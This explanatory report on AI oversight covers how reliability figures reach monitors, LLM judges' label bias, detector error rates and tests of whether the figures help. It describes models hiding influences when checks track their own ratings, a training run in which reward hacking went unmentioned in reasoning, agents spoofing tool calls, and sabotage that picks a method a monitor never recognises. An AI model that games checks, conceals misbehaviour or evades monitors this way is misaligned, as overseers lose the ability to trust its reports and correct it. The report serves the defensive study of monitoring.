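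When the verifier reserved 10% of its checks for parts chosen regardless of the agent's ratings, about 98% of the ratings were true, nearly as many as when it chose every part that way. Two other proper scoring rules gave almost the same results, so how the verifier chose its checks mattered more than the penalty formula.

The researchers then tested five real models: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.7-Plus, Qwen3.6-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each chose from a menu of possible reports, including a truthful one and one that hid everything by rating it zero. When the menu gave the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always hid everything if checks followed the ratings, and nearly always chose the truthful report if checks didn't. When the models had only a description of the rule, they adapted to it much less. In repeated games with feedback, they hid more influences when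 checks followed the ratings, most clearly in the two strongest models.

The menu result mostly shows that the models follow instructions to maximise a reward, since choosing the largest number from a list takes no cunning. The weaker result without the numbers suggests that current models seldom work out such incentives for themselves. Training could lead to the same behaviour, because it strengthens whatever earns reward, whether or not the model understands why. The study didn't train any models, so it doesn't show how quickly this would happen.

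A developer also can't assume that 10% is enough. A model with only one influence to report, of strength 0.5, still benefits from hiding it unless at least a quarter of the checks are independent of the rating. In the confidence example, an honest report of 0.7 always gets a review, so random checks would have to cover more than three-quarters of high-confidence outputs before the model stopped benefiting from reporting 0.95 instead.

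A less demanding fix is to make each penalty larger when the check was less likely. If the overseer checks 10% of high-confidence outputs and multiplies those penalties by ten, reporting 0.95 has an expected penalty of 0.27, and honest reporting again has the lower expected penalty, at 0.21. This works for any share above zero, but when the share is small the penalties are rare and large, so training on them would be slow and erratic. It also requires that a check reveal the truth. A reviewer can rerun a calculation but may be unable to establish whether an explanation of a model's motives is right.

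### When training raises the score

A score is informative because it measures something that usually goes along with being right. Training can break that link. Suppose an overseer reads 100 transcript summaries, and 54 of the 60 that cite line numbers are right, compared with 16 of the 40 that don't. A scoring program that gives 0.9 to summaries with line numbers and 0.4 to the rest is perfectly calibrated on these summaries.

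Now suppose the developer trains the summariser to get higher scores. The easiest change is to add line numbers to every summary. All 100 then score 0.9, but only 70 are still right, so the score no longer distinguishes good summaries from bad ones. An overseer told that the program was well calibrated last month would be worse informed than one that had never seen the score. Economists call this Goodhart's law. The natural language autoencoders described earlier have a related weakness, since their training rewards reconstruction, which can improve while false claims remain.

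An accident at Google is a real example of training pressure on something that overseers read. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was unintentionally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any released model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

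A monitor that counted those words would have shown cheating falling by more than half while it was probably increasing. If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

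This is only an analogy for reliability information, because Google's penalty acted on reasoning, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison for confidence scores or explanation ratings. But the conditions are similar, since in both cases training acts on a signal that overseers use to find out about something else. Developers can use a similar safeguard by keeping the score out of training and holding back a second score, or a set of labelled cases, to test whether the first is still informative. Choosing between versions of a tool by their scores applies the same pressure more weakly, so the held-back test should play no part in that choice either.

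### Labels that work as bare authority

An overseer may respond to a label simply because it sounds authoritative. Researchers test for this by putting different labels on identical content, so that the label carries no information about quality.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The judges scored sets of 20 story ingredients that language models had picked from a list of 200. The prompt called each set either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. On a scale from 1 to 7, the same sets scored 0.43 points higher on average when they were labelled as the judge's own, and all ten judges favoured sets with that label. The true source of a set had no detectable effect.

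When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1, so it didn't make judges more generous on every measure.

Credentials can have much larger effects on older judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts, then swapped the labels and asked again. For creative writing, swapping "educated" and "uneducated" author labels changed how often Qwen3-235B chose a given text by 74 percentage points. Swapping "human" and "language model" changed the six judges' choices by 7 to 45 points. Labels for the author's gender had little effect.

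The judges rarely gave the label as a reason. In the creative-writing test, no judge mentioned the human or machine label in more than 1.5% of its explanations. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that judges influenced by labels attributed their choices to clarity, fluency or completeness. There were exceptions on factual questions, where Qwen3-235B mentioned the education label in 76% of its explanations. Still, a judge's explanation may not mention the influence of a reliability label, so a developer needs to test for it by changing the label and comparing the verdicts.

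Researchers have studied expert labels mostly in ordinary question answering. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that uninformative opinions moved models much more when the prompt credited those opinions to human experts than to friends or other language models. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) compares four levels of expertise and finds that the effect depends on how senior the endorser seems.

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely resembles an overseer reconsidering a verdict. Models answered yes-or-no questions from medical, scientific and legal texts, and then learned that another assistant disagreed. In the cleanest comparison, the other assistant gave the same two-sentence argument whether or not it was described as a specialist. Describing it as one increased reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points in three models, but by an average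 of only 2.0 points across four newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

Reversing an answer can correct a mistake, but a model that is usually right has more correct answers to spoil, as with the warnings that spoiled agents' good work. At 90% accuracy, reversing helps only if the model reverses wrong answers at more than nine times the rate it reverses right ones. In Tang and Lin's main test, which didn't include the newer models, disagreement from a supposed expert who gave no reasons lowered the accuracy of all five models by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Some of that loss came from the disagreement itself rather than the expert label. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 2.4 points less when the disagreement came from a supposed expert than when it was anonymous.

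The researchers assigned the labels in these experiments without regard to quality, so a judge that knew this would have ignored them. Outside a laboratory, a specialist's opinion is often more reliable, and an overseer that ignored all such information would make different mistakes. Tang and Lin also found that models rely more on sources described as more reliable. True labels can help an overseer only if it responds this way, but then false labels can mislead it. Yang and colleagues' search agents hardly responded to "High" and "Low" labels, so a cheat would have gained little from a false one.

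Human overseers would be no safer. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) concludes that source labels bias people's judgements of faulty arguments more than they bias language models' judgements.

### Whether withholding the figures is safer

If a developer gave the overseer no reliability figures, to avoid the risk of false ones, the overseer would still have to decide how much to trust each tool. It might judge by how fluent or authoritative the output sounds.

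The experiments support part of this objection. When Chae and colleagues removed the labels, most judges still gave higher scores to their own selections. That preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. So withholding a label can remove the bias it causes. However, the selections were sentences from a fixed list, so they didn't differ in writing style. A report written by another model does have a style that could influence an overseer, and Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which the length, tone and position of an answer swayed judges.

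The explanations in *The Silent Judge* don't show that judges rely on fluency when they see no labels. When a label has changed a judge's verdict, the judge may praise the text's fluency only to give a respectable reason for the change.

A developer can't get a neutral result by writing "reliability unknown" either. Marioriyad and colleagues found that GPT-4o favoured texts labelled as human-written over texts attributed to an "unknown source", by 7 points on factual questions and 14 on creative writing. It even slightly preferred texts labelled as machine-written to those from an unknown source.

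The strongest reason against withholding all reliability figures is that the overseer would still see claims the developer doesn't control. A tool's report could describe its findings as "verified", and a watched system could claim it had permission for what it did. The overseer would have no independent figure to check those claims against. Withholding makes more sense for unchecked figures from the tool's maker or the watched system. An error rate that an independent tester measured on unseen cases is harder to fake than a confident tone, even if the overseer gives it too much weight.

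## How should reliability information be supplied, and how can one test whether it helps?

A developer can measure a tool's error rates only on cases where the developer knows the right answer. These cases can come from a labelled test set, bad behaviour that testers plant, or later events that reveal which verdicts were wrong. All three sources have biases, and the estimated error rates are least certain for rare behaviour, which is usually what an overseer is looking for.

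### Where the figures come from

To label their test set, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how much was at stake in each conversation, from 1 to 10. They discarded conversations with ratings between 4 and 7 or uncertain ratings. Labels that people assigned by hand to some of the conversations largely matched GPT-4o's. But removing the borderline conversations makes the test easier, so the probe probably does worse in ordinary traffic, where it has to score those too.

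Labelling mistakes distort reliability estimates most when bad cases are rare. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sabotage, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Suppose reviewers find all 100 but also mislabel 1% of the harmless transcripts as sabotage. They then have 199 transcripts labelled as sabotage, of which the detector flagged about 95. The detector's measured true positive rate is 48%, although its real rate is 90%.

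AI reviewers make mistakes like these. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that analysed transcripts from the Hugging Face attack repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence.

Planted cases avoid the labelling problem because the testers know what they planted. But planted sabotage may be easier to spot than real sabotage. A model that misbehaves because testers told it to may be less likely to hide it, and AuditBench's success rates varied a lot with the method used to train the hidden behaviour.

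Later outcomes are the most realistic source of reliability information, but they are usually incomplete. If people review only the 585 flagged transcripts, they will find 90 cases of sabotage and never learn about the other 10, so the detector will appear to catch every case. Reviewing some unflagged transcripts as well would correct this in principle, but a random sample of 500 of them has about a 59% chance of containing no sabotage.

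Sometimes nobody keeps the records that such a count needs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both logging and the blocking of harmful content. The filters stopped nothing in these chats, whatever their true positive rate in tests. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. A false positive rate of only 1 in 100,000 would produce about 1,300 false alarms in 133 million chats, so we can't tell from the number of flags alone how many were real.

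### How uncertain a measured rate is

Suppose testers plant 20 cases of sabotage and a tool catches 18. The measured true positive rate is 90%, but a tool with a real rate of 75% would do at least this well about 9% of the time. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty. If $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

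$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The 95% confidence interval for a result of 18 out of 20 runs from 70% to 97%. Narrowing it to about five points either side would take roughly 140 planted cases.

This matters more when the overseer uses the tool to clear transcripts than when it uses the tool to find suspicious ones. With a false positive rate of 5% and a base rate of 1%, a flagged transcript has a 12% chance of containing sabotage at the low end of the interval and a 16% chance at the high end. Those figures are close enough for most purposes. The chance for an unflagged transcript falls tenfold, from 0.3% at the low end to 0.03% at the high end, so clearing transcripts requires many more planted cases.

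The chance that a flagged transcript contains sabotage depends more on the false positive rate. If the testers tried only 100 harmless transcripts and the tool flagged 5, the interval for that rate is 2% to 11%, and the chance of sabotage after a flag could be anywhere from 8% to 30%. Harmless transcripts are plentiful, so testers can narrow the interval by trying more of them. If the tool flagged 500 out of 10,000, the interval would be 4.6% to 5.4%.

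These intervals account only for chance in which cases the testers used. They apply to real use only if the real cases are like the planted ones and the tool runs on all of them. monika_j and Hobbhahn separate two claims for independent evaluators to check: that monitors cover every place where a company runs agents, and that they would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred. A monitor that catches 90% of the sabotage it reads, but reads only 60% of the agents' work, catches 54% overall.

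The range of transcripts a monitor reads can also change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended its offline monitoring, which reviews transcripts after the event, to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents. A rate measured before that change may not hold for the transcripts the monitor has read since.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

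Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) evaluates the company's monitoring and uses it as part of the case that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises one of the report's arguments, that a model trying to cause serious harm would have to think about it so often that the monitoring would catch the model at least once.

This can be true even of a weak monitor. If it catches 30% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that it catches at least one of ten is

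$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

But suppose the monitor always recognises three of ten methods of sabotage and never the other seven. Its true positive rate across the ten methods is still 30%. A model that picks one method at random and keeps using it has a 70% chance of going unnoticed, however many times it tries. The two monitors have the same overall rate, so testers should also report results for each method of sabotage.

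Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. He says the company ran an evaluation in which models had unintended open internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. According to him, it found out only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

METR published its own assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause the harm. They had less faith in the safeguards, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

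This review was fairly light, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and didn't test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Still, the review is a useful example of how little one may learn from a published detection figure. Readers who saw more of what the monitoring had missed trusted it less, but an automated overseer given only the published figures would have had no reason to lower its trust.

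The figures also go out of date. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from pre-release tests of models, that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. If that continues, true positive rates measured on older models will tend to be too high for newer ones. Developers would need to rerun their planted cases on each new model rather than once a year.

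### Estimating error rates from agreement

When labels are scarce, a developer can estimate tools' error rates from how often the tools agree. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) does this with Weaver, a method that combines unreliable checkers of a model's answers, though the paper concerns ordinary answers, not oversight. If there are enough labels, Weaver counts how often each checker is right. Otherwise, it uses the few it has to estimate the base rate and works out the checkers' error rates from their votes, assuming that their errors are independent.

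With three detectors the calculation is short. Let *π* be the base rate and $g_i$ the gap between detector *i*'s true and false positive rates. Let $c_{ij}$ be the amount by which detectors *i* and *j* flag the same case more often than they would if their flags were unrelated. Then

$$c_{ij} = \pi(1-\pi)\,g_i\,g_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{\pi(1-\pi)\,c_{23}}.$$

The developer can observe every quantity on the right except *π*. Once it knows the gap, it can find both error rates from how often the detector flags anything.

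The method depends heavily on the independence assumption when bad cases are rare. Suppose 1% of cases are sabotage, and each of three detectors has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, when one raises a false alarm, each of the others has a 5% chance of raising it too. If that chance is really 13%, the formula treats the shared false alarms as correct detections and estimates each detector's true positive rate at 95% instead of 70%. Evaluators could easily miss an overlap this small.

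*Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) adapts Weaver to a design task and lets the checkers abstain. Like Weaver, it drops any checker that votes the same way on nearly every case. This makes sense when good and bad layouts are both common, but it could be a serious mistake in monitoring. The rule could drop the detector in the running example, which votes "harmless" on 94% of transcripts because most of them are harmless.

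### Combining the tools in code

Once a developer has error rates, a program can use them without showing them to the overseer. The table combines the detector from the example with a tool that has the same rates as McKenzie and colleagues' probe (43% and 1%). It assumes a base rate of 1% and independent errors.

| Detector | Probe | Chance that the transcript is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Flags it | Flags it | 89% |
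| Flags it | Doesn't | 9.5% |
| Doesn't | Flags it | 4.4% |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | 0.06% |

If missing a bad transcript is 15 times as bad as doing a review, the program should send a transcript to review when the chance that it is bad is above 6.7%. That means reviewing every transcript the detector flags and ignoring flags from the probe alone. A rule that counts votes can't do this, because it treats a flag from the detector alone the same as a flag from the probe alone. A language model might work out this policy from four error rates, a base rate and the relative harm of a miss, but there is no reason to make it do so for every transcript.

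Code can't recognize when a transcript is in a language new to the detector, or when a harmless discussion of sabotage has triggered the probe. An overseer with the figures in its prompt could recognize both, but it might use the figures as little as Yang and colleagues' agents used their labels. Code may not help much either, since Wang and Vemuri found that routing recovered a third or less of the possible improvement.

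A developer can have a program calculate the chance that the transcript is bad, and let the overseer change the result only by naming something specific that the program didn't take into account. The developer can then count how often those changes were right, and stop allowing them if most were wrong.

### A cheap probe before an expensive monitor

McKenzie and colleagues' two-stage monitor, which was tested on overseeing AI conversations, is one of the better-supported designs. Combining a probe with a language model kept its advantage for a given amount of computation even when the language model was small and did worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. The best language model caught 55% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 43% for the probe. Neither is good enough to block users by itself, but a false alarm from the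 first stage only uses some extra computing power.

Their rule for choosing which conversations to pass to the expensive monitor would need to change for rare behaviour. It selects the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was roughly at the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. If only 1% of transcripts contain sabotage, the median transcript is harmless, and the rule would use the expensive monitor on typical harmless work instead of the cases near the top, where the probe's uncertainty matters. Passing on the highest-scoring 10% or 20% would make more sense, even though the researchers found selection by top and bottom scores less consistent on their balanced data.

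The first stage also limits how much the whole system can catch. If the probe sends 80% of the bad transcripts to the monitor and the monitor catches 90% of those, the two together catch 72%, and a better monitor can't raise this above 80%. An overseer's developer therefore needs the catch rate for the whole chain as well as for each stage.

Probes improved noticeably when their training data included even 32 labelled conversations from the setting where they would be used. But a developer with only 32 such examples has to choose between training on them and using them to measure error rates, because testing a probe on examples it trained on would make it look better than it is.

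### Choosing tools by a reliability cost

An agent can also use reliability information earlier, when it decides which tool to call. In *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave language models a prompt that assigned each tool a penalty. The penalty was 2 for a calculator, 3 for loading a database, 7 for a logistic regression, 20 for a neural text classifier called BERT, and 30 for asking a language model to answer directly. The penalty for running code rose with its length and the number of packages it used. The models had to propose two to four ways to solve a problem, add up the penalties for each, and carry out the one with the lowest total without giving up accuracy.

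The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 13 types of question about patents and research papers. These were ordinary tasks, and the models are now old. With the price list, the cost was similar or lower in 61 of the 65 combinations of model and question type. In one case, when predicting whether a paper would earn a conference talk, a model switched from BERT to the logistic regression, which cut the cost from 20 to 7.

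That result mostly shows that models can follow an instruction to minimise a number, since the models without the list didn't know the costs. It is less clear whether the answers improved. Performance was better or not significantly different in 48 of the 65 combinations. Claude's score on one question type rose from 0.40 to 1.00, but Llama 3.1's score on another fell from 0.52 to 0.05. The average score fell slightly for all five models on questions of medium difficulty, which the researchers designed so that reliable and unreliable tools would do about equally well.

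Zhang and colleagues also set the costs by judgement, not from measured error rates. Each cost combines how dependable a tool is, how easily a person can find its mistakes, and how complicated its inputs are. An auditing agent might do better with costs based on measurements, but one fixed cost per tool would still be wrong for some tasks, as in the earlier comparison of the detector and the probe. A program could also add up the costs. The researchers acknowledge that having the model write out several plans makes its prompts and answers longer.

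### Judging first and seeing the figure later

Seeing a tool's output first influenced both the fingerprint examiners and GPT-4.1. This supports having an overseer commit to a judgment before it sees the tool's verdict and reliability information.

This is easier to arrange for an AI overseer than for a person. The developer can run the model once on the transcript alone and record its estimate, then start a fresh copy that receives the transcript, the first estimate, and the tool's verdict and error rates. A program could also combine the estimate and the verdict directly, if the developer has measured the overseer's error rates and how much its errors overlap with the tool's.

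The procedure roughly doubles how many times a model reads each transcript, so it is better suited to uncertain cases than to every case. Showing the score late may also make the overseer sound more confident without making it more accurate, as happened with the people in He and colleagues' staged experiment.

### What to write in a reliability note

If the figures do go in the prompt, they need enough context to support a decision. A note for the detector in the running example might read:

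> This detector looks for sabotage in coding transcripts. It caught 18 of 20 planted cases (90%, likely range 70% to 97%) and flagged 500 of 10,000 harmless transcripts (5%). We tested it in November 2026 on the current coding agent, with the agent's reasoning visible, and have not tested it without the reasoning. The second detector also flags about half of the harmless transcripts that this one flags. About 1 transcript in 100 contains sabotage, so about 15% of the transcripts this detector flags contain it. Any transcript that you think has more than a 2% chance of containing sabotage should go to review.

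The note gives the two rates separately because "95% accurate" could describe very different detectors. The counts show how much testing lies behind each rate. The date and test conditions help the overseer notice when a case differs from those tested, such as when it involves a newer agent or a transcript with no reasoning. The overlap is included so that the overseer doesn't treat a second flag as fresh evidence, and the last two sentences give the results of arithmetic it might otherwise get wrong. Chu and Huang's weaker models still made poor decisions when they had exact probabilities, so the threshold may be the most useful line in the note.

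Numbers are more precise than words ("low reliability" could mean 60% or 5%), and a program can check them. But Yang and colleagues' agents changed their behaviour slightly more in response to "High" and "Low" than to 0.95 and 0.10. A note can include both, with the number first and then words explaining what to do about it.

The developer should put the reliability note outside the transcript and tell the overseer that any note inside it is not genuine, because the watched agent could forge one. MINT Research reports that at least 96 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contained successfully spoofed tool calls, so text that looks like a tool's report can come from the agent.

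### A test with five conditions

An experiment can test whether a note like this helps. Suppose a monitor reads a transcript and a tool's verdict on it, then decides whether to accept the verdict. The testers, who know which verdicts are right, give the monitor the same cases under five conditions.

| Condition | What the monitor receives with the verdict | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
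| No information | Nothing | The starting point |
| Instruction alone | An instruction to consider how reliable the verdict is | General caution, compared with no information |
| Random score | The instruction and another verdict's score | Seeing any number, compared with the instruction alone |
| True score | The instruction and the verdict's own score | The information itself, compared with the random score |
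| Swapped label | The instruction and a score that points the wrong way | The harm from a false label, compared with the true score |

Testers should create the random scores by shuffling the true scores, which keeps the range and average the same. For the swapped condition, they can reverse the order, giving the highest score to the verdict that had the lowest. If they are testing an error rate for a whole tool instead of a score for each verdict, they need at least two tools with different rates, because a single rate can't be shuffled or swapped.

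The last condition matters because a monitor could gain from true scores by following them blindly, and such a monitor will do badly when a score is false. The best result would be a monitor that gains a lot from true scores and loses little from swapped ones, because it checks the transcript when the score and the evidence disagree. A monitor that makes the same decisions with true and swapped scores isn't using them.

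Testers should also measure how well a program does by applying a simple threshold to the true score. If the monitor improves when it sees the score but still does worse than the threshold, that is a reason to use the score in code. It would also be worth repeating the first condition, because a language model changes some of its decisions from one run to the next even when its input is the same.

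A test should count the monitor's acceptances of right and wrong verdicts separately. Suppose the tool is right on 800 of 1,000 transcripts. Without reliability information, the monitor accepts 90% of the right verdicts and 50% of the wrong ones. With the reliability score, those rates fall to 85% and 45%.

| | No information | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 720 of 800 | 680 of 800 |
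| Wrong verdicts accepted | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Correct decisions | 820 | 790 |

The score has reduced overreliance, so it would count as a success in a study that planted only wrong verdicts. But it corrected 10 errors and turned 40 right decisions into wrong ones. With these proportions, a fall of 1.25 points in the acceptance of right verdicts cancels out the benefit of a 5-point fall in the acceptance of wrong ones. If accepting a wrong verdict does more harm than rejecting a right one, testers can weight each count by the harm that type of error does.

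### How many cases the test needs

Detecting a fall in wrongly accepted verdicts from 50% to 45% takes a large test. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size (its power), the number of cases in each condition is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.45 \times 0.55\big]}{(0.5 - 0.45)^2} \approx 1{,}560.$$

All of these have to be wrong verdicts. If the tool is wrong 20% of the time, testers would need about 7,800 ordinary verdicts to find enough, so most would plant the errors or select them. They would then have to reweight the results to the real proportions of right and wrong verdicts before deciding whether the score helps overall. A test that makes four such comparisons and corrects for multiple testing needs about 2,220 cases per condition.

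Using the same cases in every condition can reduce this considerably. What matters then is how many decisions change. If the score fixes a share *b* of the monitor's decisions on wrong verdicts and spoils a share *c*, the number of cases is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{b + c}{(b - c)^2}.$$

If the score corrects the decision in 10% of cases and spoils it in 5%, about 470 cases are enough. If decisions vary so much between runs that the two conditions are effectively unrelated, *b* + *c* is about 50% and reusing the cases does not reduce the number needed.

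The harm is harder to detect than the benefit. In the example above, a 1.25-point fall in the acceptance of right verdicts, from 90% to 88.75%, would cancel the benefit. Detecting a fall that small takes about 9,500 right verdicts per condition if the testers don't reuse them. With 1,560 right and 1,560 wrong verdicts, testers could easily find a significant drop in overreliance and "no significant effect" on right verdicts, even if the score made no difference overall or made things worse. Testers should report the interval for the net change in correct decisions, or in total harm, instead of relying on two separate significance tests.

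Cases can also be too similar to count separately. Suppose testers write 78 kinds of sabotage and make 20 transcripts of each, 1,560 in all. If decisions about transcripts of the same kind have a correlation of 0.1, then under the formula used earlier for panels of judges, each set of 20 counts as about 7 independent cases, and the whole test as about 540. Writing more kinds of sabotage, with fewer transcripts of each, would make the test much stronger for the same number of runs.
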